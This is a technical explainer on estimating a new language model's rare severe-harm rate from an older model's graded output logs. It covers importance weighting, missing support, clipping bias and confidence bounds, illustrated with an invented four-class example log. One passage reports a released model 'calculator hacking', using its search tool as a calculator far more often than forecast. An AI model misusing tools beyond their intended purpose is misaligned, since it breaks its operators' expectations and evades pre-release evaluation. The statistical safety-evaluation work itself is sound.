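# Estimating rare harmful outputs from logged data with clipped importance weights and bounds for unexplored outputs

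## Reusing one model's records to estimate another model's harm rate

Off-policy evaluation is a branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates how one decision-making system would perform from another system's records. Much of it developed around web search, advertising and recommendation, where companies keep large logs of what their systems showed users and how the users responded. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked how the system that places advertisements alongside Bing search results would have performed if it had used a different scoring model while the data was collected. A live trial of the new model could also answer this, but live trials are expensive and typically take a couple of months.

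The same question arises for language models when a developer has outputs from an old model, each graded as severely harmful or not, and wants to estimate a new model's rate of severe harm without paying to grade as many outputs again. *OTROPE* (2026), a proposal for off-policy evaluation of language models, describes the usual difficulty that logged prompts, responses and feedback come from earlier models and may lag behind newer ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the classical theory assumes nobody can run the new system, but lists three options for language models: reweight the old log, generate fresh responses and score them with a calibrated automatic judge, or combine the two. The first option is the subject here.

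Severe harm is hard to measure mainly because it is rare, so a small test can miss nearly all of it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

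### Terms

In this literature, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a complete output. The *logging policy* is the model that produced the recorded outputs, together with its sampling settings. The *target policy* is the model whose harm rate the evaluator wants to estimate. Sampling settings are part of the definition because they change the probabilities of outputs. Some settings discard improbable words, which gives certain outputs a probability of exactly zero.

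The *harm label* is 1 if a judge, either a person or another model, finds an output severely harmful, and 0 otherwise. Angell and colleagues used an automatic judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. The judge's mistakes carry over into any estimate that uses these labels.

The *harm rate* is the probability that the target policy's output has harm label 1, for prompts drawn from a stated distribution. With an old log, that is the distribution of prompts the old model's users sent. If people would ask the new model different things, reweighting the outputs does not correct for the difference. Bottou and colleagues accepted a similar restriction when they assumed that users and advertisers would not react to the change whose effect they were estimating.

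The *support* of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. The *importance weight* of an output, w, is the target policy's probability of that output divided by the logging policy's. An output twice as likely under the target policy as under the logging policy has weight 2. The probability of the prompt cancels from the ratio because it is the same under both policies.

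Each record therefore needs to contain the prompt, the output, the harm label and the old model's probability of the output. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) lists these in general form as the situation, the action, the resulting score and the probability with which the logging policy chose that action. To get the numerator of the weight, the evaluator runs the new model over the old text and reads off the probability it gives to each word. This takes some computation but no grading.

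### An example log

The numbers from here on come from an invented log of 200,000 records. Its outputs fall into four classes, and all outputs in a class have the same weight.

| Class | Logging probability | Target probability | Weight | Harm rate within class | Expected records | Expected harmful records | Share of target's harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.799 | 0.89 | 0.00001 | 180,000 | 1.8 | 0.000008 |
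| B | 0.09999 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.0001 | 19,998 | 2.0 | 0.00002 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 50 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| D | 0 | 0.0005 | infinite | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| All | 1 | 1 | | | 200,000 | 4.0 | 0.000178 |

Each entry in the last column is the target probability times the harm rate within the class. The column sums to the target policy's true harm rate, 0.000178, or roughly one output in 5,600. The logging policy's harm rate is 0.00002, or one in 50,000, so the log should contain about 4 harmful records. Using the logging policy's rate for the target policy would understate the harm rate by a factor of about nine.

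Classes C and D make up a thousandth of the target policy's outputs but account for more than four fifths of its harm. A real evaluator would not have this table, because they would need to grade outputs to learn the harm rate within each class, and the records contain no outputs from class D.

### The weighted average of harm labels

The estimator multiplies each record's harm label by its weight and averages over the n records:

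estimate = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ) / n

Statisticians call this importance sampling, and researchers who work with logged data often call it inverse propensity scoring. Harmless records add nothing to the sum but still count toward n. A harmful record adds more than one to the sum if the new model is more likely than the old one to produce it, and less than one if the new model is less likely to.

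The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many hypothetical logs equals the true harm rate, provided the logging policy can produce everything the target policy can. Write q(y) for the logging policy's probability of output y to some prompt, p(y) for the target policy's, and h(y) for the harm label. The expected value of one weighted label is then:

1. the sum of q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y) over all outputs with q(y) > 0;
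2. which is the sum of p(y) × h(y) over all outputs with q(y) > 0, because q(y) cancels;
3. which is the sum of p(y) × h(y) over all outputs, and that is the harm rate for this prompt.

Averaging over prompts gives the harm rate for the whole distribution, and averaging over n records leaves the expectation unchanged.

The last step requires the support condition. The second line sums only over outputs that the logging policy can produce, because only those can enter a log. The third line sums over all outputs, so the two sums are equal only if the omitted outputs contribute nothing. In *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation methods, Owen (2018) gives the exact requirement that q be positive wherever the product of p and h is not zero. For harm, this means the logging policy must be able to produce every *harmful* output that the target policy can produce, but it need not be able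 to produce the harmless ones. An evaluator seldom knows in advance which of the missing outputs are harmless, so Angell and colleagues, who use the same estimator, require the stronger condition that the logging policy can produce every output the target policy can.

When the condition fails, the calculation stops at the second line, and the estimate falls short by the sum of p(y) × h(y) over the outputs with q(y) = 0. Sachdeva and colleagues prove the general version, in which the bias is the negative of the target policy's expected score on the actions that the logging policy never takes. Because a harm label cannot be negative, missing support can only make the new model look safer than it is.

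In the example, the estimator misses class D's contribution of 0.0001. Its expected value is 0.000078 against a true rate of 0.000178, so it omits 56% of the harm. Ten times as many records would not change that expected value, because the extra records would also come only from classes A, B and C. Sachdeva and colleagues also stress that this failure is bias and that clipping, which limits large weights to steady an estimate, does not remedy it.

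The estimate from a single log will often be further from the true rate than the expected value is. If the graders find two harmful records in class A and two in class B, which is a typical result, the weighted sum is 2 × 0.89 + 2 × 2, or about 5.8. Dividing by 200,000 gives 0.000029, a sixth of the true rate. Most of the harm that this log could in principle reveal comes from class C, but about 82% of logs of this size contain no harmful class C record.

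### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The plain estimator can give a harm rate above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If a log held ten records and one were a harmful output from class C, the estimated harm rate would be 50 / 10 = 5. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes this defect and a related one. Adding a constant to every label should raise the estimate by that constant, but with the plain estimator it generally does not. As a result, estimates of the harmful and harmless shares from the same log may not add up to 1.

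The self-normalised estimator repairs both faults by changing the denominator:

estimate = (w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The result is a weighted average of zeros and ones, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The change makes sense because, under full support, the weights have an expected value of 1, so their sum should be near n. If a log happens to contain too many heavily weighted records, the numerator and denominator both tend to be too large, and the errors partly offset each other. The method also works when the evaluator knows the two policies' probabilities only up to a constant factor, since the constants cancel.

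The estimate is slightly biased because it is a ratio, and the expected value of a ratio is not in general the ratio of the expected values. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) note that this bias vanishes quickly as the number of samples grows, and Swaminathan and Joachims prove that under full support the estimate converges to the true value.

Self-normalisation barely changes the estimate for the example log. The expected average weight there is 0.9995, because class D's share of the target policy's probability is missing. As the number of records grows, the self-normalised estimate approaches 0.000078 / 0.9995, which is still 0.000078 to two significant figures. Dividing by the average weight in effect treats the missing outputs as if they were as harmful as the average of the rest, but class D is about 2,600 times as harmful. Owen points out that the self-normalised form needs the stricter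 support condition, with q positive wherever p is positive, even for outputs with harm label 0. If q is zero for some harmless outputs that the target policy can produce, the plain estimator remains unbiased but the self-normalised one is biased upwards.

Evaluators commonly report the *effective sample size* beside either estimate. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

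effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 as a single record dominates. Owen simulated a ten-task software project to estimate the probability that it would take more than 70 days. With his first choice of sampling distribution, 10,000 samples had an effective sample size of about 4.9, and one sample carried 43% of the total weight.

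A high effective sample size is weak reassurance, particularly for rare harm, although a low one is a reliable warning. With counts at their expected values, the example log has an effective sample size of about 176,000 out of 200,000, yet it misses more than half of the harm and contains only about four harmful records. The formula uses only the weights of recorded outputs, so neither class D nor the harm labels can affect it. Owen notes that the derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers unconnected with the outcomes, although both depend on the same output. In the example the connection is strong, because the outputs with the largest weights are also the most harmful.

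### The baseline of direct counting

An alternative is to sample fresh outputs from the new model, grade them and count the harmful ones. If k of n outputs are harmful, k / n is an unbiased estimate that needs no weights or support condition. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing no harmful outputs in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit when k = 0. For small r, this limit is almost exactly 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3 / n rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, credits it to Hanley, and gives it for n above 30. If none of 200,000 fresh outputs are harmful, the 95% upper limit is 0.000015.

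An evaluator can also use the rule to decide how many outputs to grade. In the example, about 17,000 fresh outputs would give a 95% chance of at least one harmful one. That is less than a tenth of the log's size, and the sample would include class D in its proper proportion. A precise estimate requires far more outputs. By Owen's formula, a standard error of a tenth of the rate takes about 100 divided by the rate, or some 560,000 outputs here. For rarer harms, finding even one harmful output requires a large sample. Angell and colleagues note that a rate of one in a million, at a million queries a day, means about one harmful output each day, and ruling out such a rate by direct counting takes three million clean outputs. Using an existing log is most attractive at rates like these, or where each output must be graded by an expert.

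OpenAI has tried direct counting on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with earlier models, had a candidate model write the next reply, and graded the new replies with another model. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations, with a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll applied the same method to roughly 100,000 public conversations. They calculated that at that sample size a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one event, which matches the 3 / n rule.

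The rule accounts only for sampling error, and direct counting can go wrong in other ways. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using the search tool as a calculator, in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real settings, an error that grading more replies would not have fixed.

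## Sampling error when only a few records are harmful

The sampling error of direct counting depends only on the harm rate and the number of outputs. The sampling error of a weighted average of old records also depends on the weights of the harmful records, and a single harmful record can account for almost all of an estimate made from 200,000 records.

### The variance of the weighted average

Suppose the log has full support and the true harm rate is r. The variance of the estimate follows in four steps:

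1. The records are independent, so the variance of their average is 1/n times the variance of a single weighted label, wh.
2. The variance of wh is the logging policy's expectation of (wh)², minus the square of its expectation of wh, which is r².
3. Because h is 0 or 1, h² equals h, and (wh)² is the same as w²h.
4. One of the two factors of w converts logging probabilities into target probabilities, because q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)]² × h(y) equals p(y) × w(y) × h(y).

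The result is:

variance = (1/n) × (the target policy's expectation of wh − r²)

Where support is missing, r includes only the harm from outputs that the log can contain. In the example, this reachable harm rate is 0.000078. Classes A, B and C contribute 0.000007, 0.00004 and 0.0025 to the variance of wh. Class C therefore supplies 98% of the variance, although the log should contain only two class C records, harmful or not. The standard error is 0.00011, which is larger than the reachable harm rate itself.

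When harm is rare, the r² term is negligible, and the expectation of wh equals r times the average weight of the target policy's harmful outputs. Direct counting has a variance of about r/n, so reweighting multiplies the variance by that average weight. For the reachable harm in the example, the average is about 33, so the 200,000 old records give an estimate of it about as precise as 6,100 fresh outputs would. If the old model produces the harmful outputs more often than the new one does, their weights are below 1 and the log gives a more precise estimate than a fresh sample of the same size.

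### When one record carries the estimate

In the 82% of logs with no harmful class C record, the estimate averages 0.000028. Each harmful class C record adds 50 / 200,000, or 0.00025, so the average is about 0.00028 in the 16% of logs with exactly one such record and higher in the remaining 2%. The many low estimates and few high ones average to the reachable harm of 0.000078, so the estimator is unbiased for that quantity, but hardly any single log gives an estimate near it.

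An evaluator who treated the log's effective sample size of 176,000 as a count of fresh outputs would report a standard error of 0.00002, a fifth of the correct value. Suppose the graders find two harmful records in class A, two in class B and one in class C. The class C record then supplies 50 of the harmful records' total weight of 55.8, and their effective sample size is only 1.2. Removing the class C record would cut the estimate from 0.00028 to 0.00003. A grading mistake could change the estimate by as much, because each harmless class C record that a judge wrongly marks as harmful adds 0.00025.

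A more sophisticated estimator cannot fully remove this sampling error. In *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, Metelli, Russo and Restelli prove a lower limit on the error of any estimator that uses only logged data. Their proof uses a case with one rare outcome and one common outcome. If the rare outcome has logging probability q, a log of n records misses it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When the log misses it, the data are the same whatever score the rare outcome would have received, so every estimator must be wrong for at least one of the possible scores.

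Metelli and colleagues also show that the plain and self-normalised estimators do worse than this limit requires. When the weights have finite variance, the general error bound for the plain estimator grows in proportion to 1/√δ, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes that bound about seven times as wide. For an average with the light tails of a normal distribution, the bound would become only about 1.5 times as wide.

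### The normal approximation

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(V/n), where V is the sample variance of the n weighted labels, including the zeros. It assumes the average is close to normally distributed and V is close to the true variance. *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data* lists the normal approximation among four methods that health agencies use for weighted disease rates, which raise the same statistical problem.

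Bottou and colleagues omit the division by n from the normal formula in the July 2013 version of their article. The division is necessary because they define the variance there as that of a single weighted label, and the variance of an average of n independent labels is n times smaller. Their other interval formula, based on the empirical Bernstein bound, includes the division. The normal formula as printed would make the interval for the example log about 447 times too wide.

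Even the correct formula gives an unreliable interval when the log has only a few harmful records. In a typical log, with two harmful records in class A and two in class B, the estimate is 0.000029 and the interval runs from just below zero to 0.000059, which excludes the reachable harm rate of 0.000078. Such a log has no harmful records from class C, so the estimate and its estimated error are both too small. Over all logs of this size, the nominal 95% interval contains the reachable harm rate only about a third of the time. With no harmful records, V is zero and the interval contains only zero.

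### The empirical Bernstein bound

A guaranteed interval requires a limit on the averaged values, because an unseen harmful output with an enormous weight could otherwise account for any amount of harm. To impose a limit, the evaluator can choose a cap, R, before looking at the data and replace every weight of R or more with 0, which is called zeroing. The average then estimates only the *explored harm*, the part of the harm rate that comes from outputs with weights below R, and the evaluator has to account for the omitted harm separately. With R = 20 in the example, zeroing removes class C, and the explored harm is 0.000028.

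Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound for independent values between 0 and 1. Rescaled to values between 0 and R, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true mean ≤ sample mean + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

V is again the sample variance. The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and holds for any n ≥ 2. Its proof starts from Bennett's inequality, an older bound that requires the true variance. Maurer and Pontil then bound the true standard deviation using the sample standard deviation, and allow for the chance that either bound fails.

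The second term shrinks when the observed values vary little. This is the bound's advantage over Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values and would add 0.055 to the estimate in the example. The last term, often called the range term, does not depend on the observed values at all. For R = 20, n = 200,000 and δ = 0.05 it is:

7 × 20 × ln(40) / (3 × 199,999) ≈ 0.00086

The range term is about 30 times the explored harm rate. In the typical log with four harmful records, the variance term adds only 0.00004, and the upper limit is about 0.00093. The log would need about six million records for the range term to fall to the explored harm rate.

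Most of the range term comes from having to estimate the variance. If the variance were known, Bennett's inequality would give a range term of R ln(1/δ) / (3n), or 0.0001 in the example. Bottou and colleagues also consider using Maurer and Pontil's bound on the standard deviation to correct the normal interval. This correction widens the margin in the example from 0.00003 to about 0.00056, but the interval still relies on the average being close to normal.

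Later work tightens the theorem, mainly for large samples. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) attributes part of the interval's width to Maurer and Pontil dividing the failure probability equally between their two steps. At δ = 0.05, this equal split makes the interval about 11% wider than necessary in the large-sample limit. The example log is far from that limit, since its range term is about 20 times its variance term.

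Treating the two sides of the interval differently tightens the upper limit more. In *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023) advise against two-sided bounds for weighted averages of non-negative outcomes, because such averages can be far too high but can never fall below zero. An upper limit on harm only has to account for estimates that are too low, and these errors are easier to bound. For values between 0 and R, the standard inequality for that side gives an upper limit of 2R ln(1/δ) / n when every label is zero. In the example this is 0.0006, below the 0.00086 from the empirical Bernstein bound.

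### A log with no harmful records

When no record is harmful, a direct argument gives a limit only half as large. Let s be the probability that the logging policy produces a harmful output with a weight below R:

1. If none of the n records contains such an output, the 3/n rule from direct counting puts the 95% upper limit on s at about 3/n.
2. Each such output has a weight below R, so the explored harm is at most R × s.
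3. The 95% upper limit on the explored harm is therefore about 3R/n.

For the example's n and R, the limit is 60 / 200,000, or 0.0003. For the same number of fresh outputs with no harmful ones, the limit would be 0.000015. With no harmful records, the log limits the explored harm as tightly as 10,000 harmless fresh outputs would limit the whole harm rate.

The limit also holds under capping, which sets weights above R to R instead of 0, provided that the log contains no harmful records, including among those with weights above R. Without a cap or some other known maximum weight, there is no comparable limit, however large the log.

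The factor of R covers the worst case, in which all the undetected harm comes from outputs with weights just below the cap. In the example, no explored output has a weight above 2, and an evaluator who knew this could replace 20 with 2 and report a limit of 0.00003. The evaluator cannot establish this from the log alone, because outputs with weights between 2 and 20 might exist but not have appeared in it.

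### Intervals for weighted Poisson counts

Health statisticians face a similar problem with age-adjusted death rates. They count deaths in each age group, multiply each count by a weight that reflects a standard population, and add the results. If deaths in each group follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, the adjusted rate is a weighted sum of Poisson counts. Counts of harmful records also fit this model well, because each weight class contains many records and few harmful ones.

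Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, compare a method that Fay and Feuer proposed in 1997 with three later modifications. Applied to a log, Fay and Feuer's upper limit works as follows:

1. Divide the weight of each harmful record by n. Call the sum of the results y and the sum of their squares v.
2. Add one imaginary harmful record with the largest possible weight, which increases y by R/n and v by (R/n)².
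3. Find the gamma distribution whose mean is the new y and whose variance is the new v, and take its 95th percentile as a one-sided limit.

The imaginary record allows for a heavily weighted event that could have occurred but didn't. With no real harmful records, the gamma distribution becomes an exponential distribution with mean R/n. Its 95th percentile is ln(20) × R/n, or about 3R/n, as before.

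Fay and Feuer conjectured that their interval covers the true rate with at least the nominal probability, but nobody has proved this, and the evidence comes from simulations. Talih and colleagues ran 10,000 replications in each of 500 simulated settings for each scenario, and also simulated deaths from US county data. Fay and Feuer's interval achieved its nominal coverage in nearly every county with at least ten deaths.

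The modifications give narrower intervals but are less reliable when the weights vary widely. One spreads the imaginary event across all age groups instead of giving it the largest weight. Among 207 counties with highly variable weights and 10 to 19 deaths in the Black population, that version achieved nominal coverage in 155. The weights in the example log range from 0.89 to 50 before zeroing, so the original method is safer.

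These tests do not cover the smallest counts. Talih and colleagues simulated death counts averaging 10 or 20, and excluded totals below ten from the smaller runs. The standard at their agency, the US National Center for Health Statistics, was then to suppress or flag rates based on fewer than 20 events. By that standard, an estimate from a log with four harmful records would be statistically unreliable.

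### Betting intervals

A more recent method gives guaranteed intervals without a Poisson assumption or a range term as large as the empirical Bernstein bound's. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the method in earlier work, and Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) adapt it to logged data in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*. They imagine a sceptic who starts with one unit of money and bets, record by record, that a proposed value of the harm rate is wrong. The sceptic must choose each bet using only past records and may never risk going into debt.

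If the proposed value is correct, the bets are fair and the sceptic's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For a 95% interval, the evaluator rejects every proposed value against which the sceptic reaches 20 units and keeps the rest. Any permitted betting strategy gives a valid interval, but a poor strategy makes it wider.

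A simple strategy for setting an upper limit on explored harm multiplies the wealth by 1 + (v − x)/R after each record, where v is the proposed value and x is the record's weighted label after zeroing. A harmless record multiplies the wealth by 1 + v/R. With R = 20, a harmful record of weight 2 multiplies it by about 0.9. If k of the n records are harmful, all with weight 2, the wealth reaches 20 when v is about (R/n) × (3.0 + 0.105k). With k = 0, this is the familiar 3R/n.

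The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits on explored harm for n = 200,000 and R = 20 when every harmful record has weight 2.

| Harmful records | Normal approximation | Empirical Bernstein | Fay and Feuer | Simple betting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00086 | 0.00030 | 0.00030 |
| 1 | 0.000026 | 0.00090 | 0.00031 | 0.00031 |
| 2 | 0.000043 | 0.00092 | 0.00032 | 0.00032 |
| 5 | 0.000087 | 0.00097 | 0.00035 | 0.00035 |

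The normal limits are the lowest because they do not account for harmful outputs that did not appear. With zero or one harmful record, they are below the true explored harm of 0.000028. In the other three columns, the cap affects the result far more than the number of harmful records does.

The betting limit is the best supported of these for very small counts, because it is guaranteed and about a third as large as the empirical Bernstein limit. However, it is sensitive to harmful records with weights close to the cap. One harmful record of weight 19 would raise the simple strategy's limit to 0.0006, compared with about 0.00046 from Fay and Feuer's method. A more cautious bet loses less on such a record but gives a higher limit when there are none.

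Betting intervals also remain valid however the evaluator decides when to stop grading. If an evaluator grades more records because the first result was inconclusive, and then recalculates an ordinary confidence interval, the stated confidence level no longer holds. Karampatziakis and colleagues designed their method for such repeated checks, so an evaluator can recompute the limit after every batch of grades. For a complete log, they use the last interval in the sequence and suggest averaging the sceptic's wealth over several random orderings of the records.

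Their published version assumes that the weights have an expected value of 1, so it needs a change before it can use clipped weights. Zeroing and missing support both break this assumption. The assumption matters most for the upper limit, which the simplest version calculates by betting on w(1 − h), the weighted label for harmlessness. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) presents the same construction and emphasises that it does not require the largest weight. With clipped weights, however, the resulting limit covers the explored harm together with the uncovered mass, which is the share of the target policy's probability that the clipped weights do not carry. Betting on the clipped weighted harm label, as in the table, keeps the two separate.

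Evidence on the width of betting intervals comes mostly from easier cases. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) prove in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* that the interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas is narrower than existing empirical Bernstein intervals in the large-sample limit. Karampatziakis and colleagues measured widths on simulated logs of 500,000 records in which the average outcome was 0.05 or 0.5. The lower rate is about 280 times the example's true harm rate. At that rate, the example log would contain thousands of positive outcomes instead of four.

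## What clipping removes from a harm estimate

The guaranteed intervals for explored harm require a cap on the weights. In the example log, setting weights above R = 20 to zero keeps the limits finite by dropping class C, which holds 28% of the target policy's harm. A short calculation gives the exact amount of harm that clipping removes. Clipping biases estimates downward, which researchers welcome when they estimate clicks but which is dangerous when they estimate harm.

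### Capping and zeroing

Researchers use the word clipping both for capping, which lowers weights above R to R, and for zeroing, which sets them to 0. Ionides (2008) analysed capping in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, calling it truncation, while Bottou and colleagues use zeroing. With R = 20, a harmful record of weight 50 adds 20 to the weighted sum under capping and nothing under zeroing.

The difference is sometimes small in practice. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) called the two versions max capping and zero capping, and found that they gave very similar results on a commercial recommendation system. Most of the weights above their cap were enormous. A weight of 2,000 capped at 20, for example, keeps 1% of its value, which is almost the same as setting it to zero. The choice matters more in the example with class C, whose weight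 is only 2.5 times the cap.

Some methods limit the logging probability instead of the ratio. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, raise any logging probability below a fixed floor to that floor, and Gabbianelli and colleagues add a small constant to every logging probability. Both methods suit problems with few possible actions. The probability of a language model's complete output is the product of the probabilities of its words, so for a long answer it is far below any workable floor. Either method would shrink nearly all the weights of long answers to almost nothing. A cap on the ratio avoids this because two tiny probabilities can still have a moderate ratio.

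### The harm that each version loses

Write w̄ for a weight after clipping. The expected value of the clipped estimate follows from the same cancellation as before:

1. The expected value is the sum of q(y) × w̄(y) × h(y) over all outputs with q(y) > 0.
2. For any output that the target policy can produce, q(y) equals p(y) / w(y), so each term equals p(y) × h(y) × [w̄(y) / w(y)].
3. The true harm rate is the sum of p(y) × h(y) over all outputs.
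4. The lost harm is therefore the sum of p(y) × h(y) × [1 − w̄(y) / w(y)], where w̄(y) / w(y) counts as 0 if q(y) = 0.

The bracketed expression in step 4 is the fraction of an output's harm that the estimate omits. Under zeroing, this fraction is 0 for outputs with weights below R and 1 for all others, so the estimate omits exactly the target policy's probability of producing a harmful output with a weight of R or more.

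Capping removes none of an output's harm from the estimate when its weight w is at most the cap R, and removes a fraction 1 − R/w when the weight is larger. For example, it removes half the harm of an output whose weight is twice the cap, and 90% if the weight is ten times the cap. Under either version of clipping, the estimate omits all the harm from an output that the logging policy cannot produce.

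Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) prove the capping formula in *Double Clipping*, assuming that the log has full support. Ionides gives the same result as an integral and assumes that no relevant output has zero logging probability. Neither formula has a term for harm like class D's, so an evaluator has to add one when the log lacks full support. Bottou and colleagues don't need to assume full support for zeroing, because they include outputs with zero logging probability in the group with unacceptable weights.

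The table shows what each estimate of the example's harm rate contains on average.

| | Classes A and B | Class C | Class D | Total | Share of true harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.000028 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.000178 | |
| No clipping | 0.000028 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.000078 | 56% |
| Capping at 20 | 0.000028 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.000048 | 73% |
| Zeroing at 20 | 0.000028 | 0 | 0 | 0.000028 | 84% |

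Capping retains 20/50 of class C's harm, or 0.00002. A cap above 50 would restore the rest under either version, but no cap restores class D. Ionides proves that the bias from capping disappears if the cap rises without limit as the log grows. With class D missing, the estimate would instead level off at 0.0001 below the true harm.

Clipping introduces this bias but makes the estimate vary less from log to log. The standard error for the example is 0.00011 without clipping, 0.000047 with capping and 0.000015 with zeroing. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, is nearly equal for the three, at about 0.00015, 0.00014 and 0.00015 respectively. Without clipping, the estimate exceeds the true rate in the 18% of logs that contain a harmful class C record. The zeroed estimate is on average about ten standard errors below the true rate, so it is too low in practically every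 log, yet its small standard error makes it look trustworthy.

Tests on average metrics can miss the effect of clipping on a harm estimate. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which concerns advertising systems, simulated logs at seven levels of overlap between the old and new policies and applied several caps to each. The average error in the estimated value differed by at most 0.52 percentage points between caps of 10, 20 and 100. In the example, by contrast, raising the cap from 10 to 100 roughly doubles the expected harm rate, from 0.000038 to 0.000078.

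The contrast arises because class C holds only 0.05% of the target policy's probability. Removing it changes the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.0005. A change of 0.0005 would go unnoticed in a quality score that averages 0.7, but 0.0005 is nearly three times the entire rate of severe harm.

### Why an underestimate is cautious for rewards but not for harm

Most work on clipping concerns rewards, such as clicks or purchases, where higher is better. Clipping can only lower the expected value of a non-negative score, so the clipped estimate of a reward is conservative. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, point out that any lower bound on the expected clipped reward is also a lower bound on the true reward. A researcher who only wants a guaranteed minimum can therefore ignore the bias. Gabbianelli and colleagues call the similar bias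 of their own estimator a "pessimistic" adjustment.

This caution is especially useful when a program searches many candidate policies for the one with the highest estimated reward. Without clipping, one lucky record with a huge weight can make a poor policy look excellent. Clipping limits that record's contribution, so the search favours policies whose good results appear in many well-covered records.

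For harm, a lower number is better, so the same bias makes the estimate optimistic. A developer who searched for the model with the lowest clipped harm estimate would favour models whose harmful outputs the log does not cover. In the extreme case, a target policy that shares no outputs with the logging policy has an estimate of exactly zero, even if everything it produces is harmful. According to *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), the plain estimator's sensitivity to a constant added to the loss also affects such searches, and a poorly scaled loss gives degenerate results.

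Clipping also limits the expected harm estimate. No clipped weight exceeds R, so the expected clipped harm is at most R times the logging policy's harm rate. In the example, that limit is 20 × 0.00002, or one in 2,500. Even if a new model caused severe harm in half of its outputs, its expected estimate would be no higher than this.

The underestimate can still justify rejecting a model, because a lower confidence limit on the clipped harm rate is also a lower confidence limit on the true rate. A developer who has decided not to release any model that causes severe harm more than once in 10,000 outputs can reject a model whose lower limit is above that threshold. An upper confidence limit on the clipped rate does not show that the true rate is below the threshold, because it leaves out the harm that clipping removed.

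### Adjustments that do not restore the missing harm

Lichtenberg and colleagues propose to offset the downward bias by raising the smallest weights as well as lowering the largest. This double clipping reduced the mean squared error in simulations with eight actions, 300 records and full support, but they had no method for choosing the two limits.

For rare harm, the amount added by the lower limit on the weights is unrelated to the amount that capping removes. The lower limit adds weight to outputs that the old model produced more often than the new one does, while the missing harm comes from outputs that the new model produces far more often. Even at its maximum of 1, the lower limit would add only about 0.000001 to the example's estimate, compared with the 0.00013 that capping leaves out.

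Self-normalising the clipped estimate does not recover the harm that clipping removed. If clipping sets weights above the cap to zero, self-normalising assumes that the missing outputs are, on average, as harmful as the rest. Gilotte and colleagues warn that this assumption can be poor when the data contain groups with different average scores.

In the example, the outputs that zeroing removes are more than 5,000 times as harmful as the rest. Dividing by the average clipped weight of 0.999 leaves the estimate at 0.000028.

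When the log does not cover some actions, a self-normalised estimate can improve as the policy gets worse. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how moving the policy towards those actions shrinks the denominator, which raises the estimated reward without any evidence that the actions are good.

A harm estimate can fall while the true harm rate rises. Suppose further training moved all of class C's probability into class D. The true harm rate would rise from 0.000178 to 0.000228, but the expected self-normalised estimate would fall from 0.000078 to 0.000028, even without clipping.

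### Counting safe outputs instead

The evaluator can reverse the direction of the error by estimating the rate of *safe* outputs (harm label 0) and subtracting it from 1. Clipping makes the estimated safe-output rate too low on average, so the resulting harm rate is too high on average. London and Sandler use this form for rewards between 0 and 1, defining risk as 1 minus the expected reward, and show that clipping overestimates the risk on average. Flynn and colleagues include the resulting upper bound on risk in their survey.

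The label for safety is 1 − h, and the calculation for any log is:

1. The clipped estimate of the safe-output rate is the average of w̄(1 − h).
2. This equals the average of w̄ minus the average of w̄h.
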